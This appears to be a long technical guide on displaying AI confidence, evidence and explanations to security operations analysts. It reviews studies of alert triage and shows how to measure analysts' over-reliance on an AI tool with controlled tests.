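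In the second stage, people answered each case before seeing the AI's answer, yet their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence. The shift must therefore have carried over from earlier cases. It partly persisted in the third stage, after the AI was removed. People's accuracy did not change. Most had already been overconfident, though less confident than the AI, so the shift widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy.

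Feedback after every case reduced the effect. Among people who received it, confidence in the third stage was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. All the groups saw the AI's confidence, so practice could explain part of the change. The evidence that the shift harms decisions is weaker still. Li and colleagues found that people with poorly calibrated confidence made less accurate final decisions, but people who are bad at the task tend to score badly on both measures.

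An analyst's self-confidence matters when the analyst and a tool disagree. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each additional point of confidence people had before seeing it. A tool that always shows high confidence could therefore lead analysts to follow it on some alerts and become overconfident in their own judgment on others. Asking analysts for a verdict before they see the tool's keeps the tool's verdict from influencing theirs, but the many cards they recently read may still affect their confidence.

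### Two studies of security alerts

Chowdhury and Tanvir describe three interfaces for alert triage, but their results come from a program that applied a fixed rule for each one. The "baseline" escalates an alert if the raw probability of attack is at least 0.5. The "misaligned" version raises that threshold to 0.7, on the assumption that analysts who see raw confidence will wait for a high score before escalating. The "aligned" version uses a calibrated probability and a threshold of about 0.09, which follows if a missed attack is assumed to be ten times as bad as a false alarm.

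| Simulated interface | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The total cost fell to about a sixth of the baseline for one classifier and a fifteenth for the other, a smaller reduction than the "orders of magnitude" the paper claims. The lower threshold alone could explain most of the saving. The misaligned version wasn't consistently worse than the baseline, since its total cost was slightly lower for the random forest.

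The aligned interface also labels uncertainty, and escalates any "high uncertainty" alert that falls below the 0.09 threshold. This rule can never change a decision, because "high uncertainty" means a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, which is always above the threshold. An alert at 0.09, where the choice between escalating and closing is closest, gets the label "low uncertainty". A team that designs such labels should centre them on the threshold that analysts use.

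The paper also describes a study with 40 people, 25 university participants standing in for analysts and 15 practitioners. Some sentences suggest that recruitment has already happened, but Chowdhury and Tanvir say they left the study for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval. Their evidence supports setting thresholds by cost, but it can't show how analysts respond to a display.

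In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed participants triaging a sequence of alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Participants accepted recommendations in assertive language more often than hedged ones, and some cited the tool's tone as a reason. Long runs of high-confidence recommendations led them to accept more with less scrutiny, but this happened more slowly when the confidence levels varied more. Those who saw a misleading recommendation early tended to stay sceptical even after the tool improved.

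These findings fit the experiments with the general public, but the paper doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any effect, and not all the participants were SOC analysts. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with its comparison of people who did and did not see an early mistake. The study is a good source of hypotheses for a team's own tests, but weak evidence on how much wording matters.

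### From online participants to analysts

People rely more on a tool that looks more confident, and this is the most transferable result. The effect appears in tasks involving income predictions, photographs and general knowledge, and Malamas and Koutras report the same pattern with alerts. Analysts' experience might reduce the effect but is unlikely to remove it.

The results on accuracy transfer less well to security analysts. Most participants in these experiments knew little that the AI didn't, so when its confidence score was low, they had little else to rely on. An analyst who knows the network can investigate further, and might gain more from a good display than the participants did. A new analyst, or one at an outsourced SOC with little information about the customer, may be more like the online participants.

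Working conditions also differ, mostly in ways that should make analysts rely more on the display. Zhang and colleagues made people wait ten seconds before submitting each prediction and told them immediately afterwards whether they were right. An analyst with a full queue has a reason to hurry and may never learn whether closing an alert was a mistake. In the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI's influence on people's confidence was stronger and lasted longer when they received no feedback, and SOC analysts usually receive none.

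Attacks are also far rarer in a SOC than wrong answers were in these experiments. A tool that calls almost everything benign will be right hundreds of times in a row, and each correct verdict makes the next one easier to approve. None of the experiments with the general public reproduced these conditions, so their effect sizes don't indicate what will happen in a particular SOC. A team needs to test its own display with its own analysts.

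### Four facts that need separate lines

An alert card should have separate lines for the probability of an attack, its severity if real, any missing data and any disagreement among human reviewers, because each calls for a different response.

Combining probability and severity into one rating makes very different alerts look alike. A 50% chance of unwanted advertising software on a visitor's tablet and a 0.5% chance of an intruder on the payroll server could both be rated "medium risk". The first probably needs a routine clean-up and the second needs a careful investigation. An analyst who sees only "medium" has to work out which kind of alert it is before doing anything else.

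Missing data can make an estimate much less reliable without changing it. A 7% estimate based on complete logs may be the best the tool can do, but if the most informative log is missing, the same figure may be little more than the average for that type of alert. In that case, the analyst should recover the log. The missing log may itself be suspicious, since an intruder can switch off the software that records activity.

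Disagreement among reviewers may point to an unclear policy, but it doesn't measure the chance of an attack. The card should show disagreement on past alerts. It should hide colleagues' verdicts on the current alert until the analyst has recorded their own, because seeing them could sway the analyst.

### Redesigning one alert card

A hypothetical tool reports a login to a company's payroll server at 02:14 from a country where the company has no staff. The tool's card for this finding reads "Malicious, 90%".

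The team first corrects the card's 90% figure for the company's low base rate, as in the earlier calibration example, which lowers it to about 7.5%. It then checks this against 100 past alerts in its own records that came from the same rule, were on servers and had similar scores. Reviewers had fully investigated all 100 and found that 7 were attacks. The card now reads "Of 100 past alerts like this, 7 were attacks" and links to the tickets. The team always shows the actual count and never scales a smaller sample up to 100, because 1 attack in 12 alerts is much weaker evidence than 8 in 100.

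Next, the card replaces "Malicious" with "Review", because 93 of the 100 alerts were harmless. The tool's output means only that someone should look at the alert. The card also drops the red banner, because Malamas and Koutras found that people were more likely to follow visually prominent recommendations.

Severity appears on a separate line and is based on the company's list of machines and what they hold. It doesn't depend on the model's score, so it stays the same however likely the attack is.

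The team then notes on the card what data the tool was missing. The server's monitoring agent went offline at 01:50, so there is no record of what the account did after logging in. All 100 past alerts had that record. The agent's failure might be a coincidence, or an intruder might have caused it, so the team adds a warning that 7 in 100 may be too low.

The last addition is the reviewers' record. Two analysts had judged 40 of the 100 past alerts separately and disagreed on 6, mostly because they treated staff travelling abroad differently. From this, the current analyst knows to check the travel calendar.

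| Line | Redesigned card |
|---|---|
| Event | Login to payroll server at 02:14 from a country where the company has no staff |
| Chance of attack | Of 100 past alerts like this, 7 were attacks |
| If it is an attack | High severity: the server holds staff bank details |
| Missing data | Server activity since 01:50 (monitoring agent offline). The past alerts had this record, so the chance may be higher |
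| Past reviewers | Disagreed on 6 of 40, mostly about staff travel |
| Next step | Review now, and collect the missing record from the server |

The range of 3% to 14% can go on a second screen because it wouldn't change the decision. The missing-data line should stay even when nothing is missing, in which case it should read "None: all expected records present". If the line disappeared, the analyst couldn't tell a complete record from one that the tool had never checked.

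The new card takes longer to read than "Malicious, 90%", and the extra time adds up in a long queue. A team could shorten the card for low-severity alerts but should keep the lines in the same order so that analysts know where to look.

### The case against showing a number

If the team already uses a probability threshold to decide which alerts people review, the probability has served its main purpose before an analyst sees the card. Displaying it adds the risk that people will follow a wrong number without noticing that it is wrong, and that their own confidence will move towards it, as happened in the experiments. The number can also go out of date quickly, as CrowdStrike's threshold did within a week. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they observed than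 on the AI's stated confidence.

Even without a number, analysts will infer the tool's confidence from an alert's place in the queue, its colour, or the tone and length of the report. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judge reliability badly from prose. The experiment on miscalibrated percentages gave every group a number, so it can't show that a wrong number is worse than none.

Analysts need a starting probability to interpret ambiguous evidence. Suppose an analyst finds something that is five times as likely in an attack as in harmless activity. If the chance of an attack was 7%, it rises to about 27%. If it was 0.5%, it rises only to about 2.5%. Without the starting probability, the two alerts look the same. The calculation works only if the tool's score doesn't already reflect the evidence. If the score already reflects a foreign login, for example, an analyst who raises the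 estimate because of that login counts it twice. An alert card that lists the evidence behind the score makes this mistake easier to avoid.

The number is therefore worth showing only if the team has checked it against its own recent cases and keeps doing so. Until then, the card can show the event, severity and missing data without the chance of attack. A confidence figure generated by a language model, such as "90% confident", should stay off the card until it has passed the same test.

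## Displaying evidence and explanations that analysts can check

An analyst can check a score only if the dashboard also shows what the score is based on. Dashboards show three very different kinds of information for this purpose, often all labelled "explanation".

| What the dashboard shows | Where it comes from | What the analyst can check | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source evidence, such as log lines and lookup results | A query to another system | Whether the record exists and concerns this machine | Seconds with a link, minutes without |
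| A computed account of which inputs moved the score | A calculation on the detection model | Whether the score changes when the input does | A rerun of the model, which few analysts can start themselves |
| A written rationale | A language model | Whether each claim has a source and the verdict follows | One lookup per claim, plus time to judge the argument |

Only source evidence records the event. A computed account describes the model, and a written rationale can mix facts about the event with guesses.

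### When a genuine record misleads

Of the three, source evidence takes the least effort to check, and analysts at the university SOC wanted screenshots of it before they would use the Companion's drafts. But a genuine record can support the wrong verdict if a query left out important records.

In *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2025) built a tool for a commercial SOC in Eindhoven and watched four of its analysts use it on ten alerts each. The analysts judged 36 of the 40 correctly. One of the four mistakes concerned malware that was contacting its control server. The tool's ready-made queries covered the 30 minutes before and after an alert, and the analyst dismissed this one after seeing no relevant activity in the 30 minutes that followed it. The analyst knew how to search a longer period, since all four had changed the time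 window on other alerts.

An empty result can mean that nothing happened, that the query covered the wrong period, or that the log is missing. The dashboard should therefore show the system and the period searched next to every result, especially an empty one.

### Feature attribution on one failed login

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates several methods on one log line, which records a computer at 192.168.3.45 failing to log in to a server as "admin" because the server has no such account. Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, would both pick out "invalid user" and "admin" as reasons for the alert.

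SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose a detector gives these scores when SHAP replaces one or both inputs with typical values.

| Inputs left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "Admin" only | 0.30 |
| "Invalid user" only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. "Invalid user" adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its value is 0.40. "Admin" adds 0.20 or 0.40, so its value is 0.30. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. Real detectors have too many inputs to try every order, so programs usually estimate the values.

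LIME makes altered copies of the log line, scores them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. If all four versions above counted equally, LIME would also give 0.40 and 0.30. If the version with neither input counted once, the two versions with one input counted twice, and the original counted four times, the figures would be about 0.43 and 0.33. The explanation depends partly on settings the analyst never sees.

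Attributions are easy to misread when inputs overlap. Suppose the detector scores the line at 0.80 if it sees either input or both. SHAP then gives each input 0.35. Removing just one input would leave the score at 0.80, but an analyst who learns that a company script legitimately uses the name "admin" might subtract 0.35 and treat the alert as a 0.45. A dashboard that shows attributions should include a button to rerun the detector without a chosen input, so the analyst can see that the score doesn't change.

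Even a perfect attribution explains only why the detector gave its score. Addresses that begin with 192.168 belong to private networks, so this attempt probably came from inside the organisation. An intruder may already control a machine there, or someone may have left an old account name in a backup script. The attribution is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to look at what else the machine did. Attributions are more useful to the engineers who maintain the detector, because an attribution can reveal that the detector relies on something irrelevant.

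### Attention and the DeepCASE case study

Some neural networks calculate attention weights, which control how much each item in a sequence influences the result. A dashboard can highlight the items with the largest weights. DeepCASE, the alert-grouping system that left many simulated attacks unscored in the Sophos researchers' tests, uses attention in this way.

For each alert, DeepCASE collects earlier alerts about the same machine. A neural network learns to predict the current alert from them, and its attention weights estimate how relevant each one was. DeepCASE then groups sequences with similar weights and events. A person reads a sample from each group and labels the group, and DeepCASE applies that label to new alerts that fall close to it. The attention weights show which earlier alerts helped predict the current one, but these may not be the alerts that reveal an attack.

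DeepCASE's developers suggested that the weights could explain its verdicts. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues tested this in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025). They used about 24 million alerts from an educational institution and added traffic from ten attacks. An expert from the SOC that monitored the network rated how relevant each earlier alert was to the attack alerts. A second expert independently rated a random 11% of the cases.

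The researchers compared the ratings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two people or programs weight the events in the same proportions and 0 when they pick entirely different events.

| | DeepCASE and the first expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | About 25% | About 40% |
| High similarity | About 50% at 0.75 or above | Over 60% above 0.8 |
| Low similarity | About 30% at 0.25 or below, before filtering | About 20% below 0.4 |

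Teuwen and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about whether DeepCASE's explanations are correct, because they say the experts agreed with each other about as much as DeepCASE agreed with the first expert. The agreement between experts appears somewhat higher in the figures, but the second expert rated few cases, all from the same ten attacks.

High similarity can also hide an important difference. If two experts mark the same two events as equally relevant and one of them adds a third, their similarity is still 0.82, even though the third event might show that the attack succeeded.

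The experts struggled most when none of the earlier alerts seemed relevant. Attention weights normally add up to a fixed total, so the tool highlights something even then. People who rate explanations therefore need a "none of these" option. A team also shouldn't grade a tool's highlights against a single expert's judgment.

Switching off noisy detection rules brought DeepCASE's explanations closer to the expert's. This makes sense because the system considered only the last 10 to 20 alerts, depending on its settings, and a noisy rule can push a relevant alert out of that list. The strictest filtering removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts. Switching off a rule takes little effort, but the team may miss attacks that only that rule would have caught.

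Analysts check an attention display by opening the highlighted alerts and then looking through the rest, including any that came too early for the tool to process. If they skip the rest, they will see only the alerts the tool highlighted.

### Written rationales

A language model generates a rationale from the alert, the lookup results and the text it has already written. The rationale may include reasons that didn't influence the tool's verdict and omit ones that did, even though it reads like an account of how the tool reached that verdict. It can also include claims that the records don't support.

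Rastogi and colleagues' example of a good explanation has this problem. It starts from three log lines: a failed login as "admin", a successful switch from "admin" to the all-powerful "root" account, and a connection to an outside address by a networking program called netcat. The proposed narrative describes brute-force access, a gain in privileges and potential data theft, and classifies the sequence as use of the Windows command shell.

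The log records the switch to root, but it doesn't support every other part of the narrative. One failed password doesn't show a brute-force attack, and no line records a successful login. The netcat line doesn't give the amount of data sent, so theft is only a possibility, which is how the narrative describes it. The programs also suggest a Unix-like system rather than Windows. It is still reasonable to suspect an intrusion. But a reader who checked only the most alarming claim, the switch to root, would find it correct and might trust the rest.

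Checking a rationale therefore means looking up each claim separately, then searching for what the rationale leaves out. A correct verdict doesn't show that the rationale is sound, since the analysts in the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues often reached correct verdicts for poor reasons. The team can test whether a stated reason mattered by removing that fact from the input and rerunning the tool. If the verdict stays the same, the reason was either irrelevant or, like "admin" in the overlapping example, not needed.

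### What analysts say they want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 (9 in tier 1, 11 in tier 2 and 4 in tier 3). The interviewees wanted different amounts of explanation at different times.

| Role | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|
| Tier 1, during triage | A short summary, known signs of attack and the next step |
| Tier 2, during investigation | A timeline that connects related alerts |
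| Tier 3, during hunting and later review | The model's workings, its uncertainty and its behaviour over time |

Several analysts wanted local context, such as whether a user had ever opened a file at that hour. They rarely mentioned using detailed attribution charts in live work. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of practitioners, apparently found a similar need. Rastogi and colleagues cite it as finding that machine-learning tools often lack explanations with enough context to act on. Only four of its participants analysed alerts, while eight did reverse engineering.

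All of this is self-reported. The researchers recruited some participants through the contacts of earlier ones, and the tier 3 preferences come from just four interviews. In their "trust–explainability curve", trust rises with moderate detail and falls with too much. They made the curve by coding and scoring interview statements for trust and complexity and plotting the averages, so it isn't a measurement. They also report that their proposed interface cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, but they give neither the number of analysts nor the method, so a buyer should disregard that figure.

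Most worryingly, participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and well supported. One reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would save time in about 60% of cases, which ignores the effect of wrong information in the other 40%. A convincing explanation could make a poor tool more dangerous, so analysts' approval of an explanation is a bad measure of its quality.

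The researchers suggest that a tool should show technical detail according to the analyst's rank. A short first screen is sensible for tier 1 analysts, but restricting their access to the source records would be a mistake. They need those records more than anyone, because usually nobody else looks at an alert after a tier 1 analyst closes it.

### What tier 1 analysts look at

Observing analysts gives a better idea of what information they use. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with three senior experts to define four stages for investigating a network alert. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant, looks for other alerts, gathers context about the machine, and then looks for evidence of an attack and of whether it succeeded.

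Ten tier 1 analysts tested the process, and those who followed it were "2.5 times more likely" to be right, according to the abstract. Later papers by the same group report a 167% rise in the odds of a correct verdict, which is not the same as a 167% rise in likelihood. If 80% of verdicts had been correct without the process, that rise in the odds would bring the share to about 91%, which would still be a large improvement.

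Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, asked five analysts to think aloud during 400 investigations. The analysts worked in very different orders, and one went back and forth eight times between opening logs and checking addresses. A year later, four other analysts did 36 investigations with a tool that lists the four stages of an investigation, fills in some answers and prepares queries for others.

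| Information gathered | Attack alerts, without tool (44) | Attack alerts, with tool (20) | Other alerts, without tool (356) | Other alerts, with tool (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the alert | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Other alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| Context about the machine | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Evidence of an attack | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

The first two rows show the clearest gains. Without the tool, analysts seldom looked up how often a rule had fired before, perhaps because they thought they remembered. With it, they also took fewer steps on attack alerts (a median of 5.5, compared with 8 in the earlier group), but not on other alerts.

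The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers didn't assign analysts to the two groups at random, and they counted only the steps that analysts mentioned aloud. They took fewer steps to mean faster work but didn't report any times. More complete information matters because it can lead to better verdicts, but the study didn't compare verdicts.

### Better informed but not clearly more accurate

Kersten, Darré and colleagues did compare verdicts in a 2025 study. They randomly assigned cybersecurity students to work with or without an investigation tool built on the same four stages, and analysed the results of 54 students.

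| Alert | Correct with the tool (24 students) | Correct without it (30 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed scan | 21 (88%) | 23 (77%) |
| Real attack | 16 (67%) | 25 (83%) |
| Unsuccessful attempt to reach files through a web address | 15 (63%) | 11 (37%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 180 students to detect the largest one reliably. Students with the tool finished the first alert faster and took about as long as the others on the remaining two.

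The researchers conclude that the tool helped students understand the events. On the real attack, 5 of the 8 tool users who gave the wrong verdict had noticed that the attacker's connection succeeded, compared with 1 of the 5 students in the other group who gave the wrong verdict. Perhaps those five tool users understood the event but didn't know which events this SOC escalates. But across all the survey questions about the evidence, the tool group's average advantage was only 1.6 to 4.5 percentage points per alert.

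The tool may also have made students more likely to dismiss alerts in general. Students with the tool dismissed each alert more often, including the real attack. They dismissed 44 of 72 cases (61%), against 39 of 90 (43%) without it. That would raise accuracy on harmless alerts and lower it on attacks even if students learned nothing from the tool. One possible cause is the tool's row of lights, which turn green as the user ticks off each stage. Green means only that someone has looked, but users could easily take it to mean that the alert is safe. One real attack and so few students are not enough to establish this effect, but it is a reason for caution. A team can avoid the risk by marking completed checks in a neutral colour.

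### An evidence layout for one alert

The redesigned card for the payroll server login shows the chance of an attack, its severity and the missing data. A panel below can list the evidence, with one row for each claim.

| Claim | Source | Evidence against | Not checked | Raw record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The login came from abroad | Login log, 02:14: password accepted from 203.0.113.45 | The address belongs to a commercial VPN service, so the user may be elsewhere | Staff travel calendar (tool has no access) | Open log entry |
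| The hour was unusual for this account | Login history, last 90 days: 61 logins, none between 22:00 and 06:00 | None found in the payroll calendar or list of planned maintenance | Logins more than 90 days ago | Open saved query |
| An intruder may have stopped the monitoring agent | Agent status log: last message at 01:50 | The agent stopped 24 minutes before this login | Earlier logins to the server that night | Open status log |

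Each claim should be small enough for one record to support or contradict it. "The login came from abroad" meets this test, while "an attacker compromised the payroll system" would need several records. A program should copy the source text from the record, and the language model should write only the claim. This prevents the model from inventing a log line, though it can still misread one.

The "evidence against" column makes the tool look for innocent explanations. For each detection rule, the team can list the usual ones, such as a planned scan or staff travel, and have the tool check them every time. If the tool finds none, the cell should list where it searched. The column also helps when the innocent explanation is weak. In the third row, this login can't have stopped the agent, but an intruder who had got in earlier could have, so the gap is a reason for the analyst to look for an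 earlier login.

The "Not checked" column would have helped the analyst who relied on the 30-minute window. The program that runs the queries should fill it in, because a language model may omit failed lookups. The links should open the exact entry or query with the surrounding records visible. The team should also save a copy in case the original system deletes its logs.

Attributions and attention weights should go on a second screen. They can help analysts choose which record to open first, but they are not evidence that an attack took place.

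### Does more detail slow triage?

Many of the analysts whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed would object to a panel like this. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." The field study partly supports them, since one analyst kept investigating the outside address after establishing that no connection had succeeded, then dismissed the alert. Kersten and colleagues accept that a structured tool may make the simplest investigations take longer.

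Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on which alerts include the panel. Suppose reading it takes 30 seconds and a missed attack loses the team 500 hours, as in the earlier review calculation. The hypothetical team's tool flags 109 alerts a day, 9 of them attacks. Reading the panel on all 109 takes about 55 minutes, and would save as much time as it takes if it raised the share of attacks that reviewers recognise by 0.02 percentage points. Reading it on all 10,000 alerts would take 83 hours, and that share would have to rise by 1.7 percentage points.

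The team should therefore show the panel only on alerts that already deserve a review. The first screen can show just the strongest evidence on each side and the most important missing check, with the other rows one click away. For the payroll login, that means the foreign address, the VPN service and the unchecked travel calendar. An analyst who finds the trip in the calendar can contact the employee to confirm the login. If the employee denies logging in, the case needs a full investigation whatever the other rows contain.

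## Testing how far analysts rely on the tool

A clear alert card or evidence panel doesn't help if analysts approve whatever verdict comes with it. To find out whether review improves decisions, a team has to measure the accuracy of the analysts alone, the tool alone, and the two together. The acceptance rate, which is the share of the tool's verdicts that analysts accept, is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

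### What a 90% acceptance rate hides

Suppose a tool labels 100 test alerts as malicious or benign and is right about 80 of them. Analysts see each verdict and accept 76 of the right ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. With only two possible labels, an analyst who rejects a wrong verdict must choose the right one, so the final decisions are right in 76 + 6, or 82 cases. The joint accuracy of 82% is slightly better than the tool's 80%. Yet most of the tool's errors got past the people who were supposed to catch them:

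over-reliance rate = wrong verdicts accepted ÷ all wrong verdicts = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

under-reliance rate = right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%

The analysts accepted 90 of the 100 verdicts. Very different reviews could have produced the same 90%.

| Review | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Joint accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
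| Best possible | 80 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| This example | 76 | 14 | 82% | 70% | 5% |
| Worst possible | 70 | 20 | 70% | 100% | 12.5% |

Analysts improve on the tool only if they correct more verdicts than they spoil. Here they corrected 6 wrong verdicts and changed 4 right ones to wrong. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in four, so the two-point gain could easily be due to chance.

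Dividing by the wrong total can also make over-reliance look negligible. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 trial of an AI model for pathologists, counted 12 cases of harm from adopting the model's wrong answer, or 0.2% of 5,264 observations. But pathologists could adopt a wrong answer only in the 120 observations where the model was wrong, so the over-reliance rate was 10%, which is still low.

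The analysts might have made some of the accepted errors even without the tool. The team could have checked this by asking them for their own verdict on each of the 100 alerts before showing them the tool's.

| Tool's verdict | Analyst already agreed | Analyst disagreed, then switched | Analyst disagreed and held firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 66 | 10 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

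Working alone, the analysts were right in 66 + 8 + 6, or 80 cases. In 6 of the 14 AI errors they accepted, they had already made the same mistake themselves. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) excludes such cases by counting only those where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. This makes over-reliance 8 out of 14, or 57%, and under-reliance 4 out of 14, or 29%. The earlier definitions gave 70% and 5% for the same behaviour, so a team should check which definition was used before comparing its figures with others.

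### Choosing a test design

Asking analysts for a verdict before and after they see the tool's takes fewer resources than other designs because each analyst serves as their own comparison. But committing to an answer changes how people respond to advice, so the test may underestimate reliance in ordinary work, where analysts see the tool's verdict first. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of alert triage, logged "decision reversals", in which people changed their initial judgement after reading an explanation. A count of reversals alone has the same fault as an acceptance rate because it combines corrections with new mistakes, so the results also need to be sorted by whether each change was right.

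Randomly assigning analysts to the current display, a new display or no tool avoids the need for a first answer. The group without the tool shows how many mistakes people would have made anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on tutoring decisions and found that those without AI suggestions were wrong significantly less often on the questions that the AI got wrong. Expertise reduced the problem but didn't remove it, as trained tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong on 66% of those questions, compared with 76% for online participants.

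A SOC can assign the display by alert or by analyst. Assigning it by alert requires fewer people, but what analysts learn from one display can affect how they handle the next alert, much as the AI's confidence continued to affect people's own confidence after researchers removed it. Assigning it by analyst avoids most of this carryover but requires enough analysts for differences in skill to average out.

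Either design needs enough tool errors to study, but a good tool makes few. The team can plant some by attaching wrong verdicts to cases with known answers, though too many planted errors will teach analysts to distrust the tool. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency medicine, gave each person nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones, and put the incorrect ones on borderline cases so that the errors looked realistic. Three errors per person are enough to compare groups but far too few to grade an individual. If the team plants errors in live tickets, someone who knows the right answer must be able to step in before a ticket is closed. Otherwise, the team should use copies of old alerts.

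It also helps to confirm that a test can detect a known difference. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes measuring a SOC's performance by injecting synthetic attacks. It compares two configurations of the same system, one of which shows fewer irrelevant alerts. A test that can't detect the difference between two such configurations is unlikely to detect a small improvement in a display. Teams without a test system could start with *Cry Wolf* (2020), an open platform with a set of alarms based on those at a university.

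A staged release tests the tool in real work. At first, the tool judges live alerts but analysts don't see its verdicts, so the tool's accuracy and the analysts' can be measured separately on the same alerts. Groups of analysts then start using the tool in random order. Those who have started are compared with those still waiting, so a quiet month or a new detection rule affects both groups. If everyone starts at once, a before-and-after comparison can't separate such changes from the tool's effect. The tool's errors on live alerts will be rare, though, so a staged release is better at measuring time and workload than over-reliance.

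### The phishing trial with planted errors

The most informative test on security analysts combines random assignment with planted errors. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* assigned 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups. One group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons. A second group got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an AI was involved. The control group got them in random order with no AI. James Bono, who wrote the paper, works at Microsoft, which makes the agent.

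Each person judged 25 real emails. The agent had made no mistakes on the collection, so Bono planted two wrong verdicts per person. One malicious email was labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email was labelled "malicious", each with a plausible justification. The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
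|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious (planted error) | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless (planted error) | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

Analysts approved about half of each type of planted error, but the agent's misses influenced them more than its false alarms did. Roughly 26 of 56 analysts passed a malicious email that the agent had called harmless, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group. For the false alarms, the control group also called the harmless emails malicious 48% of the time, so most of the mistakes on those emails had little to do with the agent.

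The order of the queue may explain part of that gap. Analysts with the agent first saw the emails it labeled malicious, then 20 it labeled harmless, with the planted miss among them. Results from the group that had this order without the verdicts could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how that group did on the planted misses.

Bono reports a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score rose from 0.53 for the control group to 0.93 for analysts with the agent, assuming they reviewed only the emails it flagged. The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so it would have scored 1.00 alone. When Bono assumed that the agent had 80% precision and recall, analysts who reviewed its flags raised precision to 88% but lowered recall to 70%, because they dismissed some real attacks. The F1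 score of the agent and analysts together was 0.77, slightly below the 0.80 the agent would have scored alone.

The trial's figures weaken the paper's case for letting the agent resolve the emails it judges harmless. Analysts caught 54% of the planted misses even after seeing the agent's wrong verdict. If they reviewed every email, recall would be (0.80 × 0.88) + (0.20 × 0.54), or about 81%, compared with 70% if the agent resolved the emails it judged harmless. If the agent's "harmless" verdicts were hidden and analysts did as well as the control group, recall would be about 87%.

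Among 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, the extra review with visible verdicts would catch about 13 attacks that the agent missed, but analysts would also wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. Organisations would differ on whether to accept about nine false alarms for each attack caught. The gain may also be smaller in practice, because Bono made the planted misses from emails that the agent had recognised as malicious. Emails that do fool the agent may be harder for people too.

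With about 36 planted errors in each group, a team has an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the true rates are 46% and 17%. Detecting an improvement from 46% to 36% with the same chance would take about 375 planted errors in each group. Most SOCs can therefore use this method to detect a serious problem, but not to fine-tune a display.

### Whether people and AI together beat either alone

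The phishing results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

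People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
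| Classifying bird pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, analysts would do better than the tool on alerts that depend on local knowledge, and worse on alerts where they have no information the tool lacks. A team should therefore compare the two separately for each type of alert, because an overall average could hide that analysts improve the verdicts on unusual logins but make the verdicts on malware worse.

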